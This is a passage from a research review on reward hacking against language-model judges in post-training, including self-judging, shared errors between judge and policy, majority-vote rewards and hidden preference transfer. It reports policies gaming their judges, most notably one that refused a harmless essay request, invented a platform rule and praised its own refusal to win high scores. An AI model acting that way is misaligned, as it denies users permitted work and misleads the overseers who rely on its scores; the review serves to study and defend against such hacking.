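Wang's judges gave one-word verdicts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that write out their reasoning first are harder to hack. The task was following general instructions, such as requests for essays, so the study did not measure hallucination directly.

The researchers treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning before scoring. The researchers then trained three policies, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the small judges, while gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers separately.

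When the judge gave a score immediately, most policies eventually earned the maximum score from it, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Neither a KL penalty nor giving the judge a list of criteria that gpt-oss-120b had written for each instruction prevented it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Judged by these scores alone, the reasoning judges appeared to have solved the problem.

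When asked for a 350-word essay about habits and success, the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused, cited a made-up platform rule against the request, and added an assessment that praised the refusal as correct. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected. Much of its score from gpt-oss-120b therefore came from answers that were useless to the person asking. Because the rule was made up, the judge was rewarding a hallucination as well as an unnecessary refusal.

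The exploit worked on other judges too. On the creative writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the policy won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. Its win rate on the benchmark's hard prompts was lower, at 39%. The other two policies did not reach the same level. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against this pattern, but it still accepted the answers.

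A second model can therefore fail as an independent check even if the policy never trains against it. The reasoning judges may have made this more likely, because they had learned to reason like the checking model from examples of its reasoning. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without these examples, the policies again scored well only with their own judge. But resemblance can't explain everything, since GPT-4.1 was also fooled and had no part in the training.

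A judge's agreement with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers did not predict how well it would work in training. The largest non-reasoning judge, with 14 billion parameters, scored 87.8 on a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, yet the policies trained against it received far better scores from gpt-oss-120b. Wang found a clearer relationship between a judge's skill before training and the extent of hacking, but his judges had no training for the task and all gave their verdicts in the same way.

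### From mathematics to factual claims

The acceptance-rate equation applies to factual claims as well as arithmetic. The speed and extent of reward hacking in Wang's experiments are much harder to generalize to factual claims, because the judge's task is different.

Reference-free judges are likely to be easier to fool on obscure facts than on school mathematics, although Wang's experiments did not test this. A judge that writes out its working can recompute a sum from the problem, and would probably notice that 5, 8 and 28 do not add up to 31. But if the policy says that Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1790, the judge has to remember that the year was 1792. If it doesn't, longer reasoning can't supply the date, and the judge may accept 1790 because it is plausible.

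A judge given the right retrieved page only has to find the date and compare it with the one in the response, which may be easier than checking a multi-step solution. But Zhao and colleagues' judges were given the correct answer and still accepted empty responses, so evidence alone does not prevent surface exploits.

A policy can learn to solve more arithmetic problems, as Wang's larger one did with the answer key, but reinforcement learning on its own answers gives it few ways to acquire a missing fact. If accuracy stays at about 6%, as it did for Wu and colleagues' model on SimpleQA, and the policy always answers, the acceptance rate can rise substantially only if the judge accepts more wrong answers, and the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy can grow to 0.94. Being able to say "I don't know", which Wang's policies could not do, gives a policy an honest alternative, but only if the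 reward for abstaining is high enough given the judge's error rates.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) provides some evidence from outside mathematics. It is a field report on systems that review contracts, legal compliance and code. These systems improved by automatically rewriting their instructions and keeping the versions that scored best, with no change to a model's weights. In one case, the process deleted correct compliance rules because a corrupted label in the test data contradicted them. Optimisation can therefore exploit scoring errors in legal work too, but the error here was in a reference label, so the case is weak evidence of how often a judge would accept a false claim.

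## Experiments in which one model is both judge and policy

Training a model on its own verdicts requires neither a second model nor human labels. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, describe an early example from Meta, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which a model judged its own answers and was then trained on the resulting preferences with DPO. They justify the approach by the generator–verifier gap, the idea that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. If so, a model could recognise good answers that it produces only some of the time and learn to produce them more often.

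A model that judges its own answers could give high scores to its own errors. Those scores can't reveal the problem, so the value of each experiment depends on what ground truth the researchers kept out of training.

### Qwen3-4B trained on its own verdicts

Zhou measured the error rates given earlier for Qwen3-4B as a judge on GSM8K before any self-training. He then trained the model for two rounds and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, in the format that suppressed its reasoning. The same model scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance. Zhou then used DPO to train the policy on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same problem.

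The judge's instructions already included some defences, telling it to solve the problem independently and to distrust any instructions inside the answer. For the held-out check, the policy answered 1,319 test problems, and a program compared its final answers with the answer key.

Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge–truth gap, which is the acceptance rate minus accuracy, grew from 0.51 to about 0.74. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy still did not clearly improve.

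A judge that became more lenient during training could produce the same figures. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, frozen model score wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 test problems, it passed 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, although the number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the policy's errors had become more convincing. After training, the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, with arithmetic mistakes rather than surface exploits.

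Zhou also repeated the training with the answer key in place of the judge. The gap then changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. With the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 14 points in this comparison and accuracy stayed flat. Since even the answer key raised accuracy so little, this training could teach the policy little arithmetic. The difference in acceptance is more informative, because acceptance rose only when the judge gave the reward.

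Larger models were not much safer. After self-training, the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 across Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model was the strictest judge before training, passing 44% of its own wrong answers, but it passed 93% afterward.

### How far the result extends

Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly and the judge's false-positive rate did not rise, so self-training does not always lead to hacking. In the three hacked runs, at least 40% of the answers hit the length limit, compared with 14% before training. Qwen's accepted wrong answers had become shorter, so the two models probably exploited their judges in different ways.

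Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern more weakly. Before training, it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, so DPO had fewer accepted errors to reinforce. Zhou estimates the risk in advance from the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted, which is about 51% for Qwen3-4B and at most 13% for Llama.

This share is also small when the policy is usually right. When Qwen3-4B could reason at length, it solved 84% of the problems in a variant of GSM8K, and the gap after self-training was only 0.086. Reasoning had made wrong answers rarer, but the judge still passed 54% of them.

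On TruthfulQA, the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones, a gap of −0.041. This was Zhou's only factual test, and it could not have revealed much hacking. The policy was already truthful on 89% of the questions, so the gap could not exceed 0.107. Obscure questions that the policy usually gets wrong would have been a better test.

All of this training used DPO on pairs collected once per round. Wang's GRPO runs showed the same pattern, so the problem is not specific to DPO. But those runs used separate judges, so they don't show how fast a GRPO policy would learn to exploit a frozen copy of itself.

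### Judges from other families

If the hacking depended on identical weights, other models should have caught the errors that Qwen3-4B learned to accept. Zhou had four other judges and a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma score the policy's answers from before and after self-training. The panel accepted an answer only if all three models did. The table shows one of Zhou's three runs. The true-positive rates and fooled fractions are calculated from Zhou's figures. The fooled fraction is Wang's measure of how much of the possible rise in false positives occurred.

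| Judge | Wrong answers passed (%) | Correct answers passed (%) | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (self-judge) | 65.1 → 90.6 | 96.4 → 96.5 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 → 83.3 | 94.5 → 93.5 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 → 76.6 | 94.6 → 93.1 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 → 91.8 | 97.1 → 96.9 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 → 56.8 | 75.0 → 65.0 | 0.17 |
| Panel of three families | 43.8 → 55.2 | 74.9 → 63.8 | 0.20 |

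Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, although the policy had trained only on its own verdicts. Gemma's fooled fraction was higher than those of the two larger Qwen judges, even though Gemma shares no weights with Qwen. The errors also transferred from Gemma to Qwen. When Zhou gave Qwen3-4B the wrong answers from two of the hacked Gemma runs, its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% for one run and 64% for the other.

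The result for Llama is weaker evidence of a shared weakness. Zhou points to the shrinking difference between the rates at which Llama accepted correct and wrong answers, but about half of that change came from Llama rejecting more correct answers. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose by only nine percentage points.

The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run, barely stricter than Llama alone. This was the lowest rate of the three runs, which averaged 65%. If the three judges had erred independently, they would all have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). Most of the panel's failure therefore came from each judge accepting too many wrong answers, and a smaller part came from the judges tending to accept the same ones.

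These results suggest that the main problem is showing a judge an answer and asking it for a score without giving it a reference to compare against. Sharing weights with the policy may add to the problem. The self-judge had the highest fooled fraction, but it also supplied the reward, so we would expect it to be fooled most even if it were unrelated to the policy. A model is also not always lenient towards its own errors. Before training, Llama passed 48% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 13% of its own.

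Zhou also trained the Qwen policy with Llama as the judge. On the same 128 test problems, the gap after training was 0.40 with Llama and 0.61 with the self-judge. Llama was stricter from the start, so the smaller gap is not clear evidence that using a judge from another family helps. If the rates in the table also hold on this subset, the gap grew from about 0.26 to 0.40 with Llama and from about 0.44 to 0.61 with the self-judge. The increases would then be similar, at 0.14 and 0.17, and Llama's result varied by about 0.09 between runs.

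Using the whole panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. A wrong answer earned the reward only if all three judges accepted it, and Qwen3-14B tended to accept such answers too.

### A judge that answers first

Zhou then changed how the judge reached its verdict. Telling it to recompute the solution and to reject when uncertain helped only a little. After self-training, it still passed 71.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 89% on the same problems under the ordinary instructions. He next required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which it could still see, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, and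 the judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time.

Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished gave almost the same result. The judge then passed about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, both before and after self-training. Making Llama answer first also worked, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems as a judge, so its limit was about 7%. With instructions only to recompute the answer, it accepted wrong answers at ten times that rate. The answer it was shown must therefore have influenced its supposedly independent solution.

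The method also worked as a training reward. In three runs with Qwen3-4B as both policy and hidden-answer judge, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. In three runs with Gemma as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the judge, the judge accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers. The method prevented hacking in both cases, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The protection would be weaker in many real uses than in these experiments. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge but about 21% as a policy, because Zhou had suppressed the policy's reasoning. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that answered first could reason and had 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256. If the policy could reason as freely as its judge, the two would solve about the same problems, and a frozen copy might repeat the policy's mistakes on hard problems. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated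 errors would weaken the protection.

His experiment on programming problems shows what happens when the judge can't solve the task. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, a judge chose among them, and hidden tests determined which programs worked. With Qwen3-1.7B as its own judge, the gap grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.59 with 16, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. No weights changed, so choosing the answers a judge prefers can produce a large gap without any training.

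With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the gap for 16 programs was 0.38, and it fell to 0.23 when the judge had to write its own solution first. For Qwen3-1.7B, the same requirement raised the gap from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

Factual questions pose a similar difficulty. A program could turn a claim about a book's date into a question and ask the judge first, but a judge that doesn't know the year would also reject the correct date, which pushes the policy towards abstaining. If the judge answers only 6% of the questions correctly, the limit on false positives is 94%, which guarantees little. The method also needs answers short enough to match exactly, and Zhou leaves extending it to open-ended text for future work.

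### Self-judging that improved the policy

Simonds and colleagues obtained better results with a frozen self-judge and GRPO. They first trained their policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 2, 3, 5 and 7, the player can reach 19 with 7 × 3 − 2. The judge saw only the final expression, and a program computed the true result as a held-out check.

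The researchers tried four sets of instructions for the judge. With three of them, the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the reward diverged from the true success rate. With the fourth and most explicit set, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as a policy trained on the program's verdicts. But the researchers had repeatedly revised those instructions to reduce false positives, and finding false positives required ground truth.

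On simple integrals, the judge initially accepted about 10% of incorrect answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones. The policy kept improving, although the false-positive rate rose gradually. These initial error rates help explain why this experiment went better than Zhou's. A correct answer earned about 0.8 more reward than a wrong one on average, whereas the difference for Zhou's judge was only 0.31.

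In a final experiment, the model wrote its own practice integrals, solved them and judged the solutions. It then scored 43% on the qualifying exam for an MIT integration contest, which Simonds and colleagues report as an 8% improvement over the untrained model. They marked the final answers by hand, so the score did not depend on the self-judge. They note that GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so a one-point difference is less than one problem.

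*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a self-judge with larger judges on medical and scientific questions. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the self-judge was a frozen copy of it. Each question came with a rubric, and the judge decided whether the answer met each criterion. The method calculates how strongly each token of the answer influenced a favourable verdict and gives the more influential tokens a larger share of the reward.

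The policy's average score over four test sets rose from 34.3 before training to 44.6 after training with the self-judge. Training with judges of 7 to 30 billion parameters raised it to between 44.7 and 45.3, so a much larger judge added less than one point. The difference is probably small largely because the rubric tells the judge what a good answer contains, so a small model can check for things it would not have thought of on its own.

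These scores come from a larger language model that applied the same kind of rubric, and they do not measure truthfulness, because an answer can meet every criterion while making a false claim that no criterion covers. The study's only test of scientific knowledge with an answer key was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The policy scored 26.1% after training with the new method and 24.7% after ordinary GRPO. Guessing among four options would average 25%, so this test provides no evidence that self-judging made the model more accurate.

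*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the model as the judge in a baseline for tasks such as recognising sentiment or humour in recordings of people. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B without human labels and tested it on four held-out test sets. A language model graded the answers in two of them. The last column shows their own method, which uses the same frozen copy in a different way. All scores are averages of three runs.

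| Test set | Untrained | Direct self-judging | Comparative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentQA (intentions) | 55.25 | 57.33 | 58.48 |
| MOSEI (sentiment) | 64.86 | 67.35 | 70.93 |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 63.11 | 60.44 | 69.46 |
| PrefEval (user preferences) | 44.72 | 46.73 | 75.38 |

Direct self-judging helped a little on three test sets and hurt on the fourth. In the comparative method, the frozen copy writes tests that could decide between two conflicting answers. If one answer interprets "Nice job" as praise and the other as sarcasm, one test might be whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The copy then checks each test against the recording, and the answer with the most support gets the reward.

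In both columns, the judge has the same weights as the untrained policy, so the difference between the columns comes from the procedure. This agrees with Zhou's finding that how a judge reaches its verdict matters a great deal. However, the tasks are very different from answering factual questions. The comparative method works because the recording contains the evidence, and a reference-free judge of a biography has no such source to consult.

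### A self-judge that checks claims against Wikipedia

In RLFH, a method from Wen and colleagues that rewards factual accuracy, the model judges its own statements against Wikipedia passages. It labels each statement correct, wrong or too uncertain to settle, and also notes whether the statement was hedged.

They trained two policies on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. For each policy, they compared four judges: the live policy itself, a frozen copy of it, and two models from other families. The average score is the share of correct statements per answer, averaged over HotpotQA, a second question set, and biographies. The last three columns cover only biographies.

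| Policy | Judge | Average score | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (untrained) | 0.638 | 20.9 | 23.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.643 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.666 | 20.8 | 17.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Frozen copy | 0.668 | 19.1 | 16.9 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Live policy | 0.668 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 59.3 |
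| Llama-3.1-8B | None (untrained) | 0.639 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.663 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 97.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.679 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 95.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Frozen copy | 0.675 | 15.1 | 8.9 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Live policy | 0.686 | 17.3 | 11.0 | 79.1 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that the live self-judge works best because it had the highest average score on Llama and tied for the highest on Qwen. This is weak support for preferring it, since its lead over the next judge on Llama was 0.007 and the scores are reported without margins of error. The results show that self-judging with evidence was not obviously harmful.

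The table also allows a fairer comparison than the one the researchers make. Qwen and Llama each served as a frozen judge for both policies, so averaging over the two judges cancels any general difference in their skill. The two policies gained 0.030 and 0.036 (0.033 on average) with their own frozen copies as judges, and 0.028 and 0.040 (0.034 on average) with each other's models as judges. Sharing weights with the judge therefore made practically no difference to this score.

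Self-judging may have affected how much the policies said, but not in a consistent direction. With outside judges, the Llama policy's biographies went from 17.7 correct facts to 7 or fewer, while self-judging preserved most of the detail. With self-judging, the Qwen policy stated fewer correct facts than with either outside judge, and it declined about 40% of the biographies, up from 27% before training. The score excludes declined questions, so a policy can raise it by declining to write about people it has little information on.

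The final check was also done by a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which compared statements with Wikipedia. It is much larger than the training judges and was not used to compute the reward, but it belongs to the same family as one of them. The comparison includes no false-positive rates for the judges, and a false statement that both the judge and the larger model accepted would count as correct. Wen and colleagues warn that a model could produce false statements and then confirm them.

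A live judge may also become better or worse as its weights change. *StraTA* (2026) reports an improvement in an agent that identified problematic steps in its own work. When GPT-5.5 checked these self-judgments, their accuracy rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps. Part of the rise could have come from the agent making fewer bad steps, which would make "no problem" the right verdict more often. The F1 score, which depends on finding the bad steps and raising few false alarms, rose less, from 77.1% to 84.9%. The self-judgment was only a small addition to a reward for completing the task, so the agent had little to gain from judging itself leniently.

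Of these experiments, the one by Wen and colleagues comes closest to varying only how the judge is related to the policy while training with a factuality reward. All its judges had evidence to read, so they depended less on knowledge stored in their parameters. A stricter test would remove the evidence and train the same policy against each of three judges with equal initial error rates: a copy of the policy, another model from its family, and a model from a different family. Researchers would then have to check the policy's claims by hand or against an answer key.

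## Why shared parameters change the reward

A judge that shares parameters with the policy can distort the reward in four ways. It may miss the policy's factual errors because it makes the same ones. It may favour text like its own. Its verdicts may shift as the policy trains, and its scores may pass on preferences that nobody meant to reward. Some of these problems require identical weights, while others can arise between models from different developers.

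### Five relations between judge and policy

| Relation | What judge and policy share | Effect of a policy update on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Live shared weights | All parameters, throughout training | The judge changes at every step |
| Shared backbone | Most parameters, with a small head or adapter for each role | The judge changes if the backbone trains |
| Frozen copy | All parameters at the start | None, and the policy gradually moves away from it |
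| Same family | Usually no parameters, but probably much training data and similar methods | None |
| Unrelated model | No parameters, though the training text probably overlaps | None |

The boundaries depend on the training setup. Training often changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, so a judge that runs without it is in effect a frozen copy. Researchers may also replace a frozen copy with the latest policy after each round, so that the judge changes only between rounds. A copy can also have its own instructions or further training, which makes its verdicts differ from those of the policy it came from.

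### The same factual errors

Suppose a policy gives 100 hallucinated answers to short questions, and an independent judge rejects 80 of them. A judge with the same knowledge as the policy rejects only 30, because its weights contain most of the same errors. Both judges accept 90% of correct answers. An accepted answer earns +1, a rejected answer earns −1, and an abstention earns 0.

| | Independent judge | Same-knowledge judge |
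|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations accepted | 20 | 70 |
| Average reward for a hallucination | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Reward for abstaining | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward for a correct answer | +0.80 | +0.80 |

The policy earns more by abstaining than by giving these answers when the judge is independent, but it earns more by hallucinating when the judge has the same knowledge. With the same-knowledge judge, raising the abstention reward to 0.60 would restore the threshold for answering to a 50% chance of being right. The signal would still be weak, because a correct answer earns only 0.40 more than a wrong one, compared with 1.40 under the independent judge.

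Suppose a GRPO group has four answers, three of which make the same false claim, while the fourth is "I don't know". If the judge shares the error, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the abstention gets an advantage of −1.73. If the judge catches the error, the scores are −1, −1, −1 and 0, and the abstention gets +1.73.

A same-knowledge judge is probably better at catching guesses than misconceptions. A policy that hasn't learned when a book was published may answer 1788 once and 1793 the next time, and a copy of it may assign each year a low probability. If the policy consistently gives the same wrong year, the copy will probably accept it. If the judge catches 30 of 100 hallucinations, training could remove those 30 and leave the other 70. The policy would hallucinate less, but the judge would accept every remaining hallucination, so its false-positive rate would rise to 100%.

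For their errors to overlap, models must share knowledge, but they don't have to share weights. Copies of the same model share the most errors, and models from one family probably share more than unrelated ones. Unrelated models can still learn the same misconception from the same websites. In Zhou's arithmetic experiments, judges from three families accepted the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Adding another copy to the same-knowledge judge would catch almost none of the 70 accepted hallucinations, while adding the independent judge would catch 56 if errors were fully independent.

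A judge needs its stored knowledge less when it has evidence. That may be why sharing weights made almost no difference to factual precision when Wen and colleagues gave their judges Wikipedia passages.

### A preference for familiar text

A judge may rate an answer highly because it resembles what the judge would write. Researchers call this self-preference when a model rates its own text, and preference leakage when a judge favours a model trained on the judge's text. Preference leakage can therefore occur even when the two models share no weights.

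The preference is easiest to see when the reward is the probability that the judge assigns to the text. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used such a reward and showed that, apart from a constant, its average value is

−KL(policy ‖ judge) − entropy of the policy

The KL term favours a policy whose probabilities match the judge's, and the entropy term favours a policy whose answers vary little. Their sum is highest when the policy always writes the text to which the judge assigns the highest probability. Because the score sums the log-probabilities of all tokens, it also tends to favour short texts.

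In Kim and Choi's experiments, the judge was the model that the policy started from, with added instructions or fine-tuning. The part of the score that different judges had in common had a correlation with the policy's own probabilities of 0.98 for fine-tuned judges and 1.00 for instructed ones. The reward therefore mostly reinforced what the policy already tended to write, and unusual outputs became rarer. When they subtracted the starting model's log-probability from the reward, the policy changed about a sixth as much.

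For factual claims, such a reward would favour a familiar falsehood over an unfamiliar truth. However, a hallucination judge normally assesses whether a claim is correct, and its verdict need not follow the probability of the text. In Zhou's experiments, for example, Llama was stricter with its own wrong answers than with Qwen's. Self-preference is a risk whenever the judge is a copy of the model, but its size has to be measured.

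### A judge that changes with the policy

When the judge shares the policy's current weights, the average reward can rise even if the answers stay the same. Suppose a policy incorrectly dates a book to 1790 in 60% of its answers and correctly dates it to 1792 in the other 40%. The judge scores these answers 0.5 and 0.7, for an average reward of 0.58. If an update leaves the answers unchanged but raises the judge's score for 1790 to 0.9, the average reward becomes 0.82.

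GRPO treats each score as a fixed number, so it does not search for such changes directly. But with live weights, the update that makes "1790" more probable also changes the judge. If generating a claim and accepting it depend on the same stored association, each accepted error could make the next acceptance more likely. A researcher can detect this by having the judge rescore a saved set of answers later, since any change in those scores must come from the judge.

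A shared backbone carries the same risk if its weights are being trained, but a frozen copy does not. There is little experimental support for the idea that this risk matters in practice. Wen and colleagues found that judges whose weights kept training did no worse than frozen copies, but those judges also had evidence that constrained their judgments.

#### Why rewarding the majority answer entrenches it

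Some methods replace the judge's verdict with a reward for agreement among the policy's own answers. The policy answers a question several times, and answers that match the most common one earn 1 while the others earn 0. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove that training on this reward pushes the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

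In a simplified example, the policy answers 1790 with probability 0.40, 1792 with probability 0.35 and 1791 with probability 0.25. In a large sample, 1790 wins the vote, so the average reward equals the probability of answering 1790. The policy can raise its reward only by giving that answer more often. This widens 1790's lead, so it wins the next vote too, until the policy gives almost no other answer. The reward does not depend on the true date, which is 1792. If 1792 had started as the most common answer, the same training would have made the policy reliably right.

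Small samples make the outcome less predictable. With eight answers, 1792 would win some of the votes, and an unlucky or lucky series of votes could make it the favourite. A KL penalty also keeps the probability below 1, but usually not by much. If 1790 always wins and p is its starting probability, the best policy under a penalty with weight β gives it with probability

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

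For p = 0.40 and a weight of 0.2, this is 0.99. Even a weight of 1 leaves it at 0.64. (The formula ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation.)

Zhang and colleagues point out that a model answering "0" to every mathematics problem would earn the full reward for agreeing with itself. But in their tests on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on its majority answers solved 78.2%, the same share as when trained with GRPO on the correct answers. This is probably because its most common answer was usually right. They also report that performance under majority voting collapsed as training continued. Converging on the most common answer would do more harm on obscure facts, where a small model's most common answer is often wrong.

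A self-judge that answers the question first and then compares the policy's answer with its own can behave in much the same way. If it has the same weights, instructions and reasoning time as the policy (Zhou's judge did not), its answer is another sample from the policy. The policy's most likely answer then matches the judge's most often and earns the most reward. Freezing the judge would not fix this, because the policy would converge on the frozen copy's most likely answer instead.

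### Preferences hidden in the scores

A judge's scores can also transmit preferences unrelated to its task. Earlier research found that a model trained on number sequences written by another model could acquire that model's traits, an effect called subliminal learning. Kim and Choi tested whether scores alone can have this effect, without the policy seeing any text from the judge.

The policies, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, learned to write lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14. The lists were not allowed to contain the animals' names. The judge was the policy's starting model, either told that it loved a certain animal or fine-tuned to prefer it. The reward was the log-probability that this judge gave to the list. Training ran for 80 GRPO steps with a KL penalty.

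Such training changes a policy for many reasons unrelated to animals, so Kim and Choi ran it in pairs. Both runs in a pair used the same starting weights and prompts, but their judges preferred different animals, such as a sloth and a lemur. Kim and Choi measured how far each run shifted the policy's log-probability of one animal's name relative to the other's, and defined the transfer, S, as half the difference between the two shifts.

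The experiment had 48 planned combinations of policy, judge type, list type and animal pair. Two failed because the untrained policy wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the other 46, the policy's preference moved in the judge's direction by a statistically significant amount, after a correction that limits false discoveries to about 5%. In six of those 17, the lists contained only numbers.

The shifts were small. In Kim and Choi's example, where S = 0.035, the relative probability of the two names differs between the paired runs by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. If one run left the names equally likely, the other would make them about 51.7% and 48.3%. Across the 17 combinations, the factor ranged from about 1.02 to 1.18. The animals named in sampled answers shifted in only two of the twelve combinations tested. Kim and Choi report a corrected test for one of those two, and that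 shift was no longer significant after correction.

#### How the preference travels

The lists contain no animals, but the judges' scores favour certain surface features. Judges scoring invented words preferred strings with letters from their animal's name, and those scoring numbers had a bias towards larger or smaller ones. Whether this affects the policy depends on which lists the judge favours. For the first update, Kim and Choi approximate the transfer as

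S ≈ learning rate × sum over lists of d × k

Here d is half the difference between the two judges' advantages for a list, and k is how much more probable the list becomes when the policy's preference for the first animal increases. If the judge gives higher scores to lists with positive k, reinforcing them also tends to strengthen the preference. Shared parameters matter because a judge built from the policy's weights is more likely to give these lists higher scores.

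An intervention by Kim and Choi supports this explanation. In two combinations, they gave both runs the average of the two judges' scores, which removed only the difference between the judges. S fell by 0.107 in one and 0.084 in the other, enough to eliminate the transfer, while the policies changed as much as before. Replacing the scores with their rank order in two combinations made no detectable difference, so the ranking alone was enough to transfer the preference.

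None of the 46 usable combinations with a judge from the other model family showed clear transfer. Neither did any of the 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, some from the policy's own family. These judges also had detectable animal preferences, but expressed them on different lists. In this experiment, sharing a model family was not enough for clear transfer, and all the clear results came from judges built on the policy's own starting model. The experiment did not include a live judge and could have missed small effects.

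#### Would it affect hallucination?

Kim and Choi tested traits closer to hallucination than a love of sloths, though they did not measure hallucination itself. Judges told to value rude, harsh or persuasive answers scored the same kinds of meaningless lists. After 80 steps, six of twelve combinations showed a clear change in how the policy described its own manner, four toward the trait the judge valued and two away from it. Forced choices between descriptions shifted toward the judge's trait by at most about one percentage point.

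A judge with a hidden preference for confident statements might similarly make a policy more assertive. However, a hallucination judge usually returns one of a few verdicts, which carries much less information than a log-probability. Real answers also differ in accuracy, and these differences could affect the verdict more than a faint preference would. For now, hidden preferences are a less pressing concern than shared factual errors, which can change the reward for hallucinating from negative to positive.

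### What a related judge does well

A judge related to the policy may have better information about what the policy knows. An outside judge can tell whether a date is correct, but not whether the policy remembered it or guessed it. Zhang and colleagues, who proved the result about majority answers, also measured how steadily a model reasons towards its answer by checking which candidate answer the model gave the highest probability at each step. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model's final answer was already the most probable at 82% of the steps in correct responses, but at only 24% in incorrect ones. This measure needs the policy's own probabilities, so an unrelated judge could not supply it. It would miss a misconception that led the model to favour the same wrong answer throughout.

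*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLCF, a method for training models to write long answers. Its reward encourages the policy to state facts its base model has already learned and to leave out others. This avoids the problem seen in the FLAME pilot, where the training answers contained facts the model had not learned.

Before training, the base model answers each question eight times, and another model checks the claims in these answers against Wikipedia. The supported claims, after filtering, become a checklist of about eleven facts per question. Supported and refuted claims also serve as training data for a small truthfulness model, which learns to score claims without searching. During reinforcement learning, the reward combines

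recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

with the average score from the truthfulness model. An answer that correctly states six of ten checklist facts, contradicts one and omits three gets a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.86. The truthfulness model covers claims that are not on the checklist. Smaller terms reward readability and the right format and discourage excessive length.

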